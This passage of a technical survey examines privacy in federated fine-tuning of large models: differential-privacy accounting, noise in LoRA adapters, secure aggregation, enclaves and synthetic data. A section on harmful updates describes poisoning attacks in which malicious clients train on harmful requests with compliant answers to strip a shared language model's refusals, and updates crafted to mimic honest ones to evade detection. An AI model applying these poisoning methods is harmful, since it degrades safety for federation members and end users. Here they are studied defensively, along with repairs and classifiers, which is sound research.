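| Epsilon | Odds multiply by at most | 50% suspicion rises to at most | 1% suspicion rises to at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 73% | 2.7% |
| 3 | 20 | 95% | 17% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% | 97% |
| 10 | 22,026 | 99.995% | 99.6% |

Known attacks usually achieve much less than these limits permit. But at an epsilon of 8, the guarantee alone would let an observer go from a faint suspicion to near certainty.

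DP also doesn't hide general facts. If a model learns that smokers often get lung cancer, anyone who knows that a patient smokes can infer that the patient has a higher risk of the disease, even if the patient's records were never in the data.

### Clipping, noise and accumulation

The most common method is DP-SGD, which changes each training step as follows:

1. The client computes a separate gradient for every record in the batch.
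2. It shortens any gradient whose norm (its length) exceeds a limit $C$. If $C$ is 1, the gradient (3, 4), which has a norm of 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8).
3. It adds up the gradients and adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of $\sigma C$ to each entry of the sum.
4. It divides the result by the batch size and updates the model.

After clipping, one record can change the sum of gradients by at most $C$, so noise proportional to $C$ can hide whether that record was included. The drawback is that the records the model handles worst, often the rare cases, tend to have the largest gradients, so clipping reduces their influence the most.

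Every step uses up some privacy. In the simplest accounting, epsilons add up, so 100 steps at 0.1 each cost 10. A tighter rule for $k$ steps gives

$$\epsilon_{\text{total}} = \epsilon\sqrt{2k\ln(1/\delta')} + k\epsilon(e^\epsilon-1)$$

With a $\delta'$ of $10^{-5}$, the same 100 steps have a total privacy loss of 5.9. Random batches reduce the loss further. If each batch contains a random 1% of the records and nobody knows which, the loss from a step falls from 1 to 0.017. Most researchers now use Rényi accounting, which tracks the total even more precisely. Analysing the model after training can't weaken the guarantee, but fine-tuning another model on the same records adds to the total loss.

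### Who adds the noise?

If the clients trust the server, it can add noise once, to the sum of their updates. Otherwise, each client has to add enough noise to protect its own upload. With $K$ clients, this makes the noise in the averaged update $\sqrt{K}$ times larger, which is about three times larger for ten hospitals and 316 times larger for 100,000 phones. Secure aggregation can reduce this difference.

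When clients add their own noise, an outsider sees only the combined model, which contains everyone's noise, while the server sees each upload with only one client's noise, so privacy against each needs its own epsilon. *Rethinking LoRA for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning in Large Models* calculates the epsilon against the server by multiplying the epsilon against outsiders by $\sqrt{N/q}$, where $N$ is the number of clients and $q$ is the share that takes part in each round. Its language experiments had 20 clients, with 20% taking part in each round, so an epsilon of 1 against outsiders meant an epsilon of 10 against the server.

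Clients may also want different amounts of noise. *WinFLoRA* (Kou, Khalil and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the server estimate how noisy each adapter is and give the noisier ones less weight, so a hospital that wants more privacy has less influence on the model. A hospital with unusual patients might also lose influence, because the estimate measures how far an adapter departs from what the other adapters have in common.

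### Hiding a whole hospital

The definition does not specify what counts as "one unit of data". This privacy unit can be a single record, a person or a whole silo, and an epsilon means little unless the reader knows which.

The strongest choice for a federation would be the silo, because it would hide everything about a hospital, even whether it took part. Xu, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *DP-FedLoRA*, use the standard formula for the noise that one release requires:

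$$\text{standard deviation} = \frac{S\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}}{\epsilon}$$

$S$ is the most that one unit can change the released numbers. Suppose a trusted server clips each hospital's update to a norm of $C$ and releases the average once. Adding or removing a hospital changes the sum by at most $C$. With an epsilon of 1 and a delta of $10^{-5}$, the server has to add noise with a standard deviation of $4.84C$ to every parameter of the sum. It then divides by the number of clients. For an adapter with 10 million parameters, the noise on the average is:

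| | 10 hospitals | 100,000 phones |
|---|---|---|
| Along any one direction | $0.48C$ | $0.00005C$ |
| Norm over all 10 million parameters | about $1{,}500C$ | about $0.15C$ |

The average update has a norm of at most $C$. With 100,000 phones, it stands out clearly from the noise, but with ten hospitals the noise is at least 1,500 times as large as the update. A smaller adapter wouldn't solve this, because ten hospitals could train only four parameters before the noise exceeded $C$. Keeping the noise within $C$ for 10 million parameters would take about 15,000 clients.

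A tighter formula reduces the noise by about a quarter, and raising epsilon to 8 lowers the norm to about $190C$. These figures are for a single release, and adding more rounds would require more noise in each one.

Silo-level DP may still be possible despite this calculation. If all ten hospitals agree on a direction, the update along it could be twice as large as the noise. If the hospitals could use public data to identify 100 directions that mattered, they could train only along those, and the noise would have a norm of $4.8C$. But they would have to find those directions before using their own data.

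Silo-level DP has another drawback that no better algorithm can remove. Suppose only one hospital treats a certain rare disease, and without its data, 1% of training runs would produce a model that recognises the disease. At an epsilon of 1, including its data could raise that share to at most 2.7%. The guarantee therefore prevents the model from reliably learning what only one member's data can teach it, even though the other members may have invited the hospital for that data.

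If the hospitals don't trust the server and each adds its own noise, as in DP-FedLoRA, the norm of the noise on the average rises to about $4{,}800C$. Xu and colleagues' formula sets $S$ to the clipping limit $C$ for two datasets that differ in one record, but the two resulting adapters could point in opposite directions and differ by $2C$. Achieving the stated epsilon would then require twice as much noise.

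### Hiding single records

Protecting one record is much easier than protecting a whole hospital, because each hospital averages over thousands of records. Suppose ten hospitals with 10,000 notes each take one step using all their data. Each clips every note's gradient to a norm of $C$ and adds noise with a standard deviation of $4.84C$ to each coordinate of the sum. Dividing by 10,000 leaves noise with a norm of $1.5C$ over 10 million parameters. Averaging the ten hospitals' results reduces this to $0.48C$, about 3,000 times less than when protecting a whole hospital. The hospitals don't need to trust the server, since each adds its noise before sending anything.

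But a patient in intensive care may have dozens of notes. An epsilon of 1 per note becomes 10 for a patient with ten notes, and delta grows too. To protect the patient, the hospital has to group the notes by person and clip their combined gradient. If the patient has also been to another hospital in the federation, the hospitals have to match their records or count each contribution separately.

Record-level DP doesn't protect facts about the institution, such as a hospital's infection rate, its prescribing habits or a sentence that its doctors paste into every note. Thousands of records can reveal these facts, so removing any one record changes almost nothing. One of the drug companies that trained OpenFold3 together might want to hide that it is working on a certain protein. Dozens of its structures would point to that, and a guarantee for each single structure would do little to hide it.

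### Why LoRA can amplify noise

If a client adds noise to both LoRA matrices, the model's update becomes

$$(B+N_B)(A+N_A) = BA + BN_A + N_BA + N_BN_A$$

Suppose $B$ and $A$ are single numbers, 2 and 3, so their product is 6. Adding noise of 1 to each makes the product 12, with error terms of 2, 3 and 1. Adding noise of 10 to each instead makes it 156, with error terms of 20, 30 and 100. The first two terms grow in proportion to the noise, and the third grows with its square.

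Wen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Differentially Private Federated Low Rank Adaptation Beyond Fixed-Matrix*, calculate the expected size of these terms. For a layer with $d$ inputs and $d$ outputs, rank $r$ and a standard deviation of $s$ for each entry's noise, their proof gives

$$\underbrace{d\,s^2\left(\lVert A\rVert^2+\lVert B\rVert^2\right)}_{\text{first two terms}} + \underbrace{d^2 r\,s^4}_{\text{last term}}$$

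The last term dominates once $r\,d\,s^2$, the expected squared norm of the noise in either matrix, exceeds $\lVert A\rVert^2+\lVert B\rVert^2$.

LoRA can be better than full fine-tuning when less noise is added. *Rethinking LoRA* compared the two on a 1,024 by 1,024 matrix. At low noise levels, adding noise to LoRA's two factors changed the matrix less than adding noise to all its parameters would have. It changed the matrix more only at higher levels, where the product of the two factors' noise dominated.

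Researchers have proposed several ways to avoid that product:

- FFA-LoRA freezes $A$, which leaves only the error $N_BA$.
- FedASK, Wen and colleagues' method, also keeps $A$ fixed while clients train. The server then computes the average of the products $BA$ in two exchanges with the clients and splits it into a new $B$ and a new $A$.
- LA-LoRA, from *Rethinking LoRA*, trains $B$ in one local step and $A$ in the next. It also smooths the noisy gradients by mixing each entry with its neighbours.
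- AS-LoRA, which Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Selection of LoRA Components in Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning*, introduce, chooses for each layer in each round whether to train $A$ or $B$. It estimates which of them would reduce the loss more.

Wen and colleagues say that FedASK updates both matrices, but its updates to $A$ can't add new directions. All clients use the same $A$ during a round, so the average update is $\bar BA$, and each of its rows is a combination of the rows of $A$. The server can only rescale and rotate the same $r$ directions within their span. With DP, FedASK is therefore limited to the directions drawn at random at the start, just like FFA-LoRA. Any gain over FFA-LoRA probably comes from better scaling.

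Alternating doesn't fully avoid the problem either. After one noisy step for $B$ and one for $A$, both matrices contain noise, so their product again includes $N_BN_A$. But the second step starts from the noisy $B$, so training can partly correct for that noise.

### How much accuracy do they lose?

All four methods protect one record. The three newer studies each compare their own method with FFA-LoRA:

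| Method | Model and test | No DP | $\epsilon$ = 3 | $\epsilon$ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FFA-LoRA | Llama-2-7B, general knowledge | 46.0% | 42.7% | 42.8% |
| FedASK | Llama-2-7B, general knowledge | 46.2% | 46.3% | 45.8% |
| FFA-LoRA | Llama-2-13B, school maths | 48.4% | 20.0% | 14.2% |
| FedASK | Llama-2-13B, school maths | 50.0% | 24.8% | 22.7% |
| FFA-LoRA | RoBERTa-Base, MNLI | – | 81.7% | 81.1% |
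| LA-LoRA | RoBERTa-Base, MNLI | – | 83.0% | 82.4% |
| FFA-LoRA | RoBERTa-Large, average of six tests | – | 74.2% | 71.9% |
| AS-LoRA | RoBERTa-Large, average of six tests | – | 82.8% | 77.6% |

Only the Llama models generate text. Fine-tuning hardly improved their general knowledge, so differential privacy had little gain to remove, and FedASK's score barely fell. Meta, which developed Llama 2, had reported 45.3% for the 7B model before any fine-tuning. On maths, where fine-tuning helps a lot, differential privacy cut FedASK's score by more than half, to 22.7%. That is below the 28.7% that Meta reported for the 13B model without fine-tuning, with eight worked examples in the prompt, though the two tests may have used different prompts.

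The maths results depend heavily on adapter size. The table shows results at rank 128, but at rank 64 FedASK's score with an epsilon of 1 improved to 40.4%, probably because there were fewer parameters to add noise to. That is the most encouraging result here for a generative model. Wen and colleagues compared the methods only at rank 128, so FFA-LoRA might have improved just as much at rank 64.

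The RoBERTa studies report no scores without DP, so its full effect on accuracy is unknown. At an epsilon of 1, FFA-LoRA scored 81.1% on MNLI with RoBERTa-Base in one study but 62.7% with the larger RoBERTa-Large in the other. Training settings evidently affected scores more than most of the differences between methods did.

Differences in labels between clients may reduce accuracy more than noise does. In an image classification test, LA-LoRA's accuracy fell only from 62.0% to 60.7% when epsilon went from 3 to 1. At an epsilon of 3, it would have been 80.8% if the clients' labels had been less skewed (a Dirichlet $\alpha$ of 0.6 instead of 0.1).

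### What the reported epsilons leave out

The FedASK and LA-LoRA proofs cover all rounds and local steps. FedASK's guarantee applies to the final matrices, so it doesn't cover the separate uploads the server receives from each client. Its theorem gives the required noise only up to an unknown constant, so nobody can calculate the exact noise level from it.

AS-LoRA's privacy accounting omits the scores used to choose between $A$ and $B$. Kim and colleagues count the training steps over all rounds and argue that the choice adds no privacy loss because it depends only on gradients that already contain noise. In their algorithm, however, clients compute the scores from raw gradients and losses and upload them without noise, and the resulting choices shape the model. To close the gap, clients would have to clip the scores and add noise to them, and the accounting would have to include them.

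None of the three privacy proofs covers hyperparameter tuning. The studies tried four to seven learning rates and reported the best results. Each run trains on the same records, so adding the epsilons gives a total of 4 for four runs at an epsilon of 1. Releasing only the best model reduces the privacy loss, but the choice still depends on private data. A federation could avoid this loss by tuning on public data, though the best settings for its own data may be different.

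### Private diffusion models

The noise that diffusion training adds to every image gives no privacy on its own, because the loss also uses that noise, and anyone who has both the noisy image and the noise can recover the original. Patel and colleagues raise this objection to an earlier method that relied on diffusion noise for some of its privacy.

In one 2025 method, the client sends the server only a noisy copy of each image and keeps the clean image and the noise private. This is local differential privacy (DP), which protects an image even from the server. The server can train on that copy indefinitely without increasing epsilon, the bound on privacy loss, but epsilon would grow if the client sent a second copy with fresh noise.

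The guarantee is very weak for whole images. For handwritten digits noised to step 400 of 1,000, epsilon is 95. Patel and colleagues therefore also calculate epsilon for a single pixel, where it is 5.2. But a patient rarely wants to hide just one pixel, and its value can often be inferred from neighbouring pixels. Patel and colleagues cite earlier research in which two-digit epsilons stopped many membership inference attacks, but they have not yet tested their own method against attacks.

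Their test with colour photos used noise only up to step 100, which raises epsilon to 45 per pixel and, by their formula, into the thousands for a whole photo. At that step the photo has a weight of 0.95 and the noise 0.32, so a person could probably still recognise what the photo shows. In return, the images were good, with an FID of 17.3 for classes of which a client had few examples, compared with 23.7 for training alone and 15.6 for training on pooled data.

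The guarantee also doesn't cover the labels, which the method treats as public. In a hospital, the label might be the diagnosis. Each client's personal denoiser is also outside the guarantee, because it trains on clean images without DP. A hospital that released its denoiser, or images made with it, could reveal information about its patients.

DP-SGD can protect whole images, and it works better when the model has been pre-trained on public data. In 2023, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues at Google DeepMind fine-tuned diffusion models that they had pre-trained on ImageNet, a large public collection of photos. With an epsilon of 10, they reached an FID of 9.8 on CIFAR-10, down from 26.2 for the best earlier private model. They also generated tissue images, and a classifier trained on these detected tumours with 91.1% accuracy, compared with 96.5% for one trained on real images. But all the data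 was in one place, and the photos were only 32 by 32 pixels. Researchers have used DP-SGD in federations for diffusion models that generate tables, but far less for models that generate images.

### Is a privately tuned model private?

Nearly all of these results rely on a base model trained without DP. *Considerations for Differentially Private Learning with Large-Scale Public Pretraining* (Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini, 2022) argues that calling the fine-tuned model private can mislead people in several ways.

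Training on data from the web can harm people, even when the data is publicly accessible. People post things for a certain audience, and others post things about them without asking. A base model can memorise a phone number from a leaked document, and the fine-tuned model may repeat it even though the fine-tuning satisfied differential privacy.

They also argue that common benchmarks make private training look more useful than it is. CIFAR-10 contains cats, trucks and ships, and so does ImageNet, so the private data add little to what the base model has already learned. Clinical notes or bank records may be unlike anything on the web. The model would then have much more to learn from private training, and the noise would do more damage. The FedASK results fit this argument, since DP lowered scores only a little on general knowledge but a lot on maths.

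Their third objection is that the best base models are so large that many people can't run them, and sending data to a company's servers may sacrifice more privacy than DP adds. This objection matters less for hospitals that run an open-weight model on their own machines.

Defenders can answer that the guarantee only ever covered the fine-tuning data and still holds for it. A hospital can avoid adding its own patients' private information to the model, even though it can't undo what a developer scraped from the web. This is a good answer if the hospital states clearly which data the guarantee covers. To the second objection, defenders can reply that public pre-training also helps with unfamiliar data, such as the tissue images, which look nothing like ordinary photos.

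Another option is to use DP in pretraining too. In 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter language model trained entirely with DP, at an epsilon of 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Google judged it to be about as capable as models trained without DP five years earlier. A federation that fine-tuned such a model with DP would have a guarantee for both pretraining and fine-tuning, but it would lose far more accuracy than if it used DP only for fine-tuning.

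### Testing a guarantee by attacking it

A proof applies to an algorithm on paper, and the software may do something else. Auditors can test it with made-up records known as canaries. They put a random half of the canaries into the training data, then use an attack to guess which ones the model has seen. If the attack flags a share $p$ of the canaries that were in the data and a share $f$ of those that weren't, then

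$$\epsilon \ge \ln\frac{p-\delta}{f}$$

For example, an attack that flags 50% of the included canaries and 1% of the excluded ones shows that epsilon is at least 3.9, so a claimed epsilon of 1 must be wrong. With an epsilon of 1, the attack could have flagged at most 2.7% of the included canaries.

In 2022, Tramèr and colleagues audited an open-source program for private training and found that it didn't meet its claimed guarantee. But an audit gives only a lower bound on epsilon, and an audit with few canaries can't show that epsilon is large. With 100 canaries in the training data and 100 left out, even an attack that classifies all 200 correctly shows only that epsilon is at least about 3.3, with 95% confidence.

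In a federation, auditors also have to attack what the server sees, because an audit of AS-LoRA's finished model could easily miss a leak in the scores that clients upload. To audit a silo-level guarantee, they would have to use an entire made-up hospital as the canary and repeat the training many times with and without it.

### Guarantees that nobody has shown yet

No one has yet trained a useful large generative model in a federation of about ten institutions while protecting each institution's entire dataset at a single-digit epsilon. Hospitals therefore can't currently rely on differential privacy to hide facts about themselves.

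A guarantee for each patient looks more achievable, but it is missing too. It would have to cover all of a patient's records at every hospital, all rounds of training and the choice of settings, and state separate epsilons for the server and for outsiders. The closest result for a language model is FedASK's 40.4% on maths problems, but FedASK protects single records in a public dataset, and its epsilon doesn't cover the choice of settings.

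No study has yet reported a large text-to-image model that several institutions fine-tuned together with a single-digit epsilon for each whole image. The best differentially private diffusion models are still trained on data held in one place, and Patel and colleagues' federated method reaches a single-digit epsilon only for individual pixels.

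## What do secure aggregation and trusted hardware protect, and what do they hide?

Secure aggregation shows the server only the sum of the clients' updates, so each client can add less noise than it would need if the server saw its update individually. FedAvg needs only this sum, because each client can multiply its update by its share of the data before sending it.

### Masks that cancel

Bonawitz and colleagues at Google published the standard secure aggregation protocol in 2017. Suppose hospitals A, B and C want to add up their updates to one parameter, which are 4, 7 and 2. Arithmetic wraps around at 100, so 113 counts as 13.

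1. Each pair of hospitals agrees on a secret random number, called a mask. A and B share 50, A and C share 20, and B and C share 81.
2. In each pair, one hospital adds the mask and the other subtracts it. A sends 4 + 50 + 20 = 74. B sends 7 − 50 + 81 = 38. C gets 2 − 20 − 81 = −99, which wraps around to 1.
3. The server adds 74, 38 and 1. The result is 113, or 13, which is the sum of 4, 7 and 2.

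The server can't work out A's update from the 74, because any update could produce 74 with the right masks. For a whole adapter, each pair agrees on one short seed and uses it to generate a mask for every parameter.

Masking adds little data and computation for ten hospitals. The adapter in the experiment on clinical notes had 41.9 million parameters, or 84 MB at 16 bits each. A sum of ten 16-bit numbers can need 20 bits, so each hospital's upload grows to 105 MB. Each hospital also generates nine masks of that size, which takes seconds.

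If C loses its connection after A and B have sent their numbers, the server gets 74 + 38 = 112, or 12, instead of 11, because the masks that A and B share with C don't cancel. To prepare for this, each hospital splits the secret used to generate its masks into shares and gives them to the others before the round. With ten hospitals, the threshold could be seven, so that any seven shares restore the secret and six reveal nothing about it. The server then collects seven shares of C's secret and removes C's masks.

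But C may only have been slow. If its number arrived later, the server could remove the masks from it too and read the update. Each hospital therefore adds a second mask of its own and splits that into shares as well. The others release shares of the first secret for a hospital that dropped out and shares of the second mask for one that stayed, but never both for the same hospital.

A server that colludes with B learns the masks 50 and 81, but the mask of 20 still hides A's and C's individual updates. The server can still subtract B's 7 from the sum and learn that A's and C's updates add up to 6. If C colludes too, the server can calculate A's update exactly. In a larger federation, colluding members who hold enough shares can also restore other members' secrets. A higher threshold makes this harder but allows fewer dropouts.

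A dishonest operator could also invent clients and group a real client with the fake ones. *Confidential Federated Computations* (Eichner, Ramage and colleagues, 2024) lists this and poor scaling among the weaknesses of cryptographic secure aggregation for phones. Ten hospitals that know one another can prevent this attack by exchanging keys directly.

### What the sum still reveals

Secure aggregation can't hide two hospitals' updates from each other, because each can subtract its own update from the sum to get the other's. With three hospitals, the same subtraction gives each one the sum of the other two updates.

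The sum of the clients' updates hides who contributed what, but it is still computed from everyone's records. An attacker may be able to recover texts from it, though this is harder than with a single client's update because more texts are mixed together. A tampered adapter can also make one client's texts stand out in the sum. Secure aggregation doesn't change the finished model, so people who prompt it can extract just as much as they could without it.

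Secure aggregation also limits how the server can combine adapters. It works with plain averaging, FFA-LoRA, RoLoRA and FedRot-LoRA, where the server needs only averages, but not with FLoRA or FLAME, where the server needs each client's separate matrices.

### Splitting the noise

If the server sees only the sum, only the total noise has to be large enough for differential privacy (DP). Each of $n$ clients can then add noise with variance $\sigma^2/n$, and the total noise has variance $\sigma^2$, the same as if a trusted server had added it.

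In the earlier example of ten hospitals that protect single notes at an epsilon of 1, each hospital can lower the standard deviation of its noise from $4.84C$ to $1.53C$, where $C$ is the clipping limit. Over 10 million parameters, the norm of the noise on the average update falls from $0.48C$ to $0.15C$.

The DP guarantee then depends on the masks. Anyone who removed them from one hospital's upload would find only a tenth of the intended noise variance, and epsilon for that upload would be roughly three times as large. Each hospital also knows its own noise and can subtract it from the total. With ten hospitals, this raises epsilon by about 5%. If five of them share their noise values with each other, epsilon rises by about 41%. The hospitals can compensate by each adding slightly more noise than their share. The noise must also consist of whole numbers, because the masks do.

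These methods don't make it practical to hide a whole hospital's contribution in a federation of ten. Splitting the noise among the hospitals only reduces the total to what a trusted server would add, which is still far too much.

### Homomorphic encryption and trusted hardware

Homomorphic encryption lets a server add numbers that it can't read. The members share a decryption key and keep it from the server. Each member encrypts its update before sending it, the server adds the encrypted updates, and the members decrypt the sum. If a member drops out, the server adds the updates that have arrived. But if one member gives the key to the server, the server can decrypt everyone's updates, unless the members have split the key so that several of them must cooperate to use it.

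The ciphertexts can be very large. Paillier, a classic scheme for encrypted addition, turns each number into 512 bytes at a common key length, so the 84 MB adapter would become 21 GB. Packing about 100 numbers into each ciphertext reduces this to 215 MB. The hospital must still compute about 419,000 ciphertexts per upload. At a few milliseconds each, that takes roughly half an hour on one processor core, though several cores can share the work.

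Trusted hardware takes a different approach. A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a protected area of a processor and its memory. *Differentially private cross-silo federated learning* (2020) lists three properties it should have: nobody outside can see the computation, nobody outside can influence it, and the hardware can prove that the computation took place inside. According to *PAPAYA Federated Analytics Stack* (2024), a client checks three things before it sends anything:

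- The fingerprint of the running program matches the published source code.
- The program started with valid settings.
- The encryption key really comes from the enclave.

The enclave decrypts the updates and adds them up like any other program, so it needs no special arithmetic. But the members have to trust the chip's manufacturer and whoever reviewed the code. They also have to worry about side channels, which are indirect clues such as timing or memory access patterns. Gascón and Raykova (2026) write in *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* that researchers regularly discover new side channels and that they expect more.

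| Method | One upload | Secrecy fails if |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 84 MB | the operator looks at the updates |
| Pairwise masks | 105 MB | too many members collude with the server |
| Homomorphic encryption (packed Paillier) | 215 MB | someone gives the server the key |
| Trusted hardware | 84 MB | the hardware or the reviewed code has a flaw |

These upload sizes are calculated for the 41.9-million-parameter adapter. At 100 Mbit/s, even the largest takes 17 seconds to send, excluding computing time. A consortium can therefore choose a method mainly by whom it trusts, although it should first time the encryption on its own machines.

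### What Google runs

Google has used secure aggregation with split noise to train models for its Gboard phone keyboard. Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward provably private learning from federated data*, describe a new system that uses trusted hardware:

1. A phone fetches an encryption key from a key service that itself runs in an enclave. It checks that a public log lists the service's code and the programs that may process the data.
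2. The phone encrypts its training examples and uploads them.
3. The key service releases the decryption key only to enclaves that run one of the listed programs.
4. The program trains the model with DP and outputs only noisy results.

Outsiders can read the programs in the log and check how they add noise. If a program crashed and repeated a noisy step, Google would get two noisy results from the same data and could average away part of the noise. To prevent this, the key service records the last release, and a restarted program can't resume from a point before it.

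Under the old system, only 8.5 million of 35.5 million available devices contributed to a Japanese language model in 38 days, because phones had to be online at the right time and finish their work. The new system collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used them all. For an English model, it cut the privacy budget, which Google measures in zCDP, to a third without noticeably affecting typing speed or how often people changed the keyboard's suggestions. At a delta of $10^{-10}$, the standard conversion shows epsilon for each device falling from 8.3 to about 4.7.

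In this system, however, the training data leaves the phone, but only in encrypted form. Google changed its definition of federated learning in 2024 so that it no longer depends on where the training takes place. A hospital that forbids records from leaving the building might not accept this arrangement.

The models are also small. *Federated Learning in Practice* (2024) predicted that trusted hardware would make federated training possible for large language models, but two years later, Google's largest model trained this way had 10 million parameters. Daly and colleagues think that much larger models may need enclaves with GPUs.

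Enclaves can already run larger models, if not train them. *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) describes an enclave in which a four-billion-parameter model sorts transcripts from Google's Recorder app by topic. Only noisy counts leave the enclave, with an epsilon of 1 per user. For Android's safety features, Google now combines secure aggregation with an enclave. Each phone sends one encrypted message, and the enclave adds the messages up without decrypting them individually, so a hardware flaw wouldn't reveal any single phone's data. Like the Recorder system, this one produces statistics and doesn't train models.

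Hospitals could train at their own sites and use an enclave only to add up their adapters. Meta's Papaya system works this way for phones. Ten adapters of 84 MB each take up less than 1 GB of memory.

### When a harmful update arrives

If the server can't see individual updates, it can't easily tell whether one of them is harmful. Ye, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning*, tested how much damage a few clients can do. They fine-tuned Llama2-7B with ten simulated clients. Seven trained on ordinary conversations from one of two public collections, LMSYS-Chat or WildChat. The other three trained on harmful requests paired with answers that complied. A classifier then judged how many of the finished model's answers to harmful requests were safe:

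| | LMSYS-Chat | WildChat |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 66.2% | 43.3% |
| Three harmful clients | 11.4% | 5.8% |
| Best robust averaging rule | 16.7% | 10.2% |
| Repair after training | 83.1% | 72.5% |

With LMSYS-Chat, the attack didn't change the model's helpfulness score on ordinary questions, so a federation that tested only that score would have missed the attack.

For the repair, the server trained the finished adapter for another 500 steps on 1,000 examples written by a separate language model. Some paired harmful requests with safe answers, and others paired ordinary requests with helpful ones. When the damaged model wrote its own examples, the repair still reached 72.7% with LMSYS-Chat, but it reached only 34.3% when the examples came from an existing dataset. The server doesn't need individual updates to make the repair, so it also works with secure aggregation.

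The repaired models were safer than the unattacked ones. Ye and colleagues started from a version of Llama2 without safety training, so the model had to learn its refusals during fine-tuning, and it evidently learned too few from ordinary conversations. Even without an attacker, the choice of conversations changed the score by 23 points. A federation should therefore test refusals, and repair them if necessary, even if it trusts all its members. But this repair deals only with answers to harmful requests, so it wouldn't correct a wrong drug dose that the model had learned from one member's data.

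Newer models are vulnerable too. In *Safe-FedLLM*, Tao, Tian and colleagues (2026) found that the share of safe answers from Llama-3.1-8B fell from 75.8% to 20.8% when 20% of the clients were harmful.

### Why robust averaging struggles

Robust averaging is meant to limit the influence of unusual updates. A trimmed mean, for example, drops the highest and lowest values of each parameter before averaging. Suppose four honest hospitals send 0.8, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.2 for one parameter, and an attacker sends 9. The plain average is 2.6, but the trimmed mean is 1.07, close to the honest average of 1.

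Now suppose the honest hospitals have very different patients and send −2, 0, 1 and 5, which also average 1. An attacker who sends 4 raises the plain average to 1.6. The trimmed mean drops the −2 and the 5, keeps the attacker's 4 and comes to 1.67, slightly further from the honest average than the plain average is. It also excludes the two most unusual hospitals, whose data may be what the others wanted.

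Harmful updates to a language model can be hard to spot even if the clients' data are similar. According to Ye and colleagues, honest and harmful clients both teach the model to answer directly and in detail, but for different requests. When the researchers compared the clients' updates, the harmful ones didn't form a separate group.

*Graph Representation Learning Augmented Model Manipulation on Federated Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how attackers can make manipulated updates imitate the statistical patterns of honest ones. When the task was sorting texts by topic, these updates reduced the shared model's accuracy by up to 26% and passed checks based on distance and similarity. However, the attacker first needs to see some honest clients' updates, which secure aggregation would hide. Secure aggregation can therefore make an attack more difficult to carry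 out, although it can also make one more difficult to detect.

A trained classifier did better than robust averaging in Tao and colleagues' main test, where 30% of clients were harmful. The model gave 77.1% safe answers with the classifier and 20.6% with the best of seven robust rules. The classifier uses the $B$ matrices in the model's first layer and was trained on labelled examples of honest and harmful updates. Ye and colleagues had found no visible groups among updates, but they only compared updates with one another. The classifier could miss an attack that doesn't resemble its training examples.

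The 77.1% also depends on the clients' cooperation. Each client trains a second adapter just for the check, and a malicious client could train that one on harmless data. A version that checks only the adapter the client contributes reached 66.0%. Both versions require the server to see each client's matrices, which secure aggregation prevents. Robust averaging has the same problem, since the server can't calculate a trimmed mean from a sum.

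### Tracing a client through the sums

*FedAttr* (Zhang, Guo and Huang, 2026) proposes a way to find out what one client trained on without asking for its update. In the paper's example, a publisher puts a hidden statistical watermark in its documents and wants to know which clients used them without permission. The server requests the summed updates of many random groups of clients. It averages the sums for groups that include a given client and subtracts the average for groups that don't. The other clients' updates roughly cancel, which leaves a noisy estimate of that client's update.

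The publisher then tests whether adding this estimate to the shared model strengthens the watermark. Because the shared model soon carries the watermark itself, a test without this comparison wrongly flagged at least 57% of the clients that had not used the documents, even when it used their exact updates. FedAttr combines the scores from five rounds. With ten clients, it flagged all three that had used the documents and no others. It added 6.3% to the training time. When the clients' data differed strongly (a Dirichlet $\alpha$ of 0.1), it flagged only 67% of the clients that had used the documents.

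But FedAttr gives up much of the secrecy it is meant to preserve. If the server has the sum of the updates from A, B and C and the sum from A and B, it can subtract one from the other to get C's update. Zhang and colleagues rule out the most revealing pairs of groups and prove a limit on how much a single estimate reveals. But in their main experiment, the server receives 100 sums of the same ten updates per round, and ten independent sums are enough to solve for all ten updates exactly. To keep updates secret from the server, a federation should allow only one sum per round, and FedAttr can't work under that limit.

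FedAttr also assumes that clients follow the protocol, so it isn't designed to detect a client that manipulates its update. Identifying such a client matters for liability as well as for repairing the model.

### Checking an update without reading it

A client can prove certain facts about an update while keeping it secret. It can use a cryptographic range proof to show that every number in its masked update lies between two limits, and a similar proof can limit the update's norm. The server rejects any update without a valid proof, which stops a client from multiplying its update by 1,000 to take over the average. These proofs wouldn't have stopped the three harmful clients in Ye and colleagues' experiment, because they trained normally and had no need to send unusually large updates.

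An enclave can check much more, because the program inside it can read every update. It could run a classifier like Tao and colleagues' or test each update on a set of harmful requests, then release only the sum of the updates that pass. The members would have to agree on the tests in advance, and even a rejection would reveal something about that member's data to the operator. Intel's OpenFL software can also run enclaves at the clients' own sites, so the server can verify which code produced an update before accepting it. This rules out altered training code, but unaltered code can still train on harmful or badly labelled data.

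Members can look for the effects of such data by testing the shared model on their own held-out records after every round. This works under secure aggregation, since every member receives the shared model. If the score suddenly drops, they can return to the previous round's model, but they won't know whose update caused the drop.

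## Can synthetic data replace the exchange of model updates?

Institutions can also avoid exchanging model updates by sending the server synthetic records that resemble their own, or a small generator that produces such records. The server then trains one model on the records from all sites. FedDDPM already generates images on the server, but uses them only to correct an averaged model. If the synthetic records were good enough, the server wouldn't need to average models.

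Sites may need to share synthetic data only once, so a slow site doesn't hold up the others in every round. They also don't have to agree on a base model, because the server can train any model on the text or images. People can also read the data and find errors, such as a wrong drug dose, before training starts, which is practically impossible with model updates.

If a site generates its data with differential privacy (DP), the server can also train a hundred models on the synthetic data and choose the best settings without increasing epsilon. This follows from the post-processing rule, under which anything computed from the output of a DP procedure keeps the same guarantee. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a survey written mostly at Google, adds that the site can delete the generator afterwards so that nobody can attack it.

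But they warn that many people wrongly assume synthetic data is inherently private. A generator trained without DP can copy its training records, so a site that shares the generator's output may be sharing its patients' data.

### Steering a public image generator

Several methods use a diffusion model that already exists, such as Stable Diffusion, and need only one exchange:

1. Each client condenses its images into a small signal and sends it to the server.
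2. The server's diffusion model generates images of every class, using the signal to imitate that client's images.
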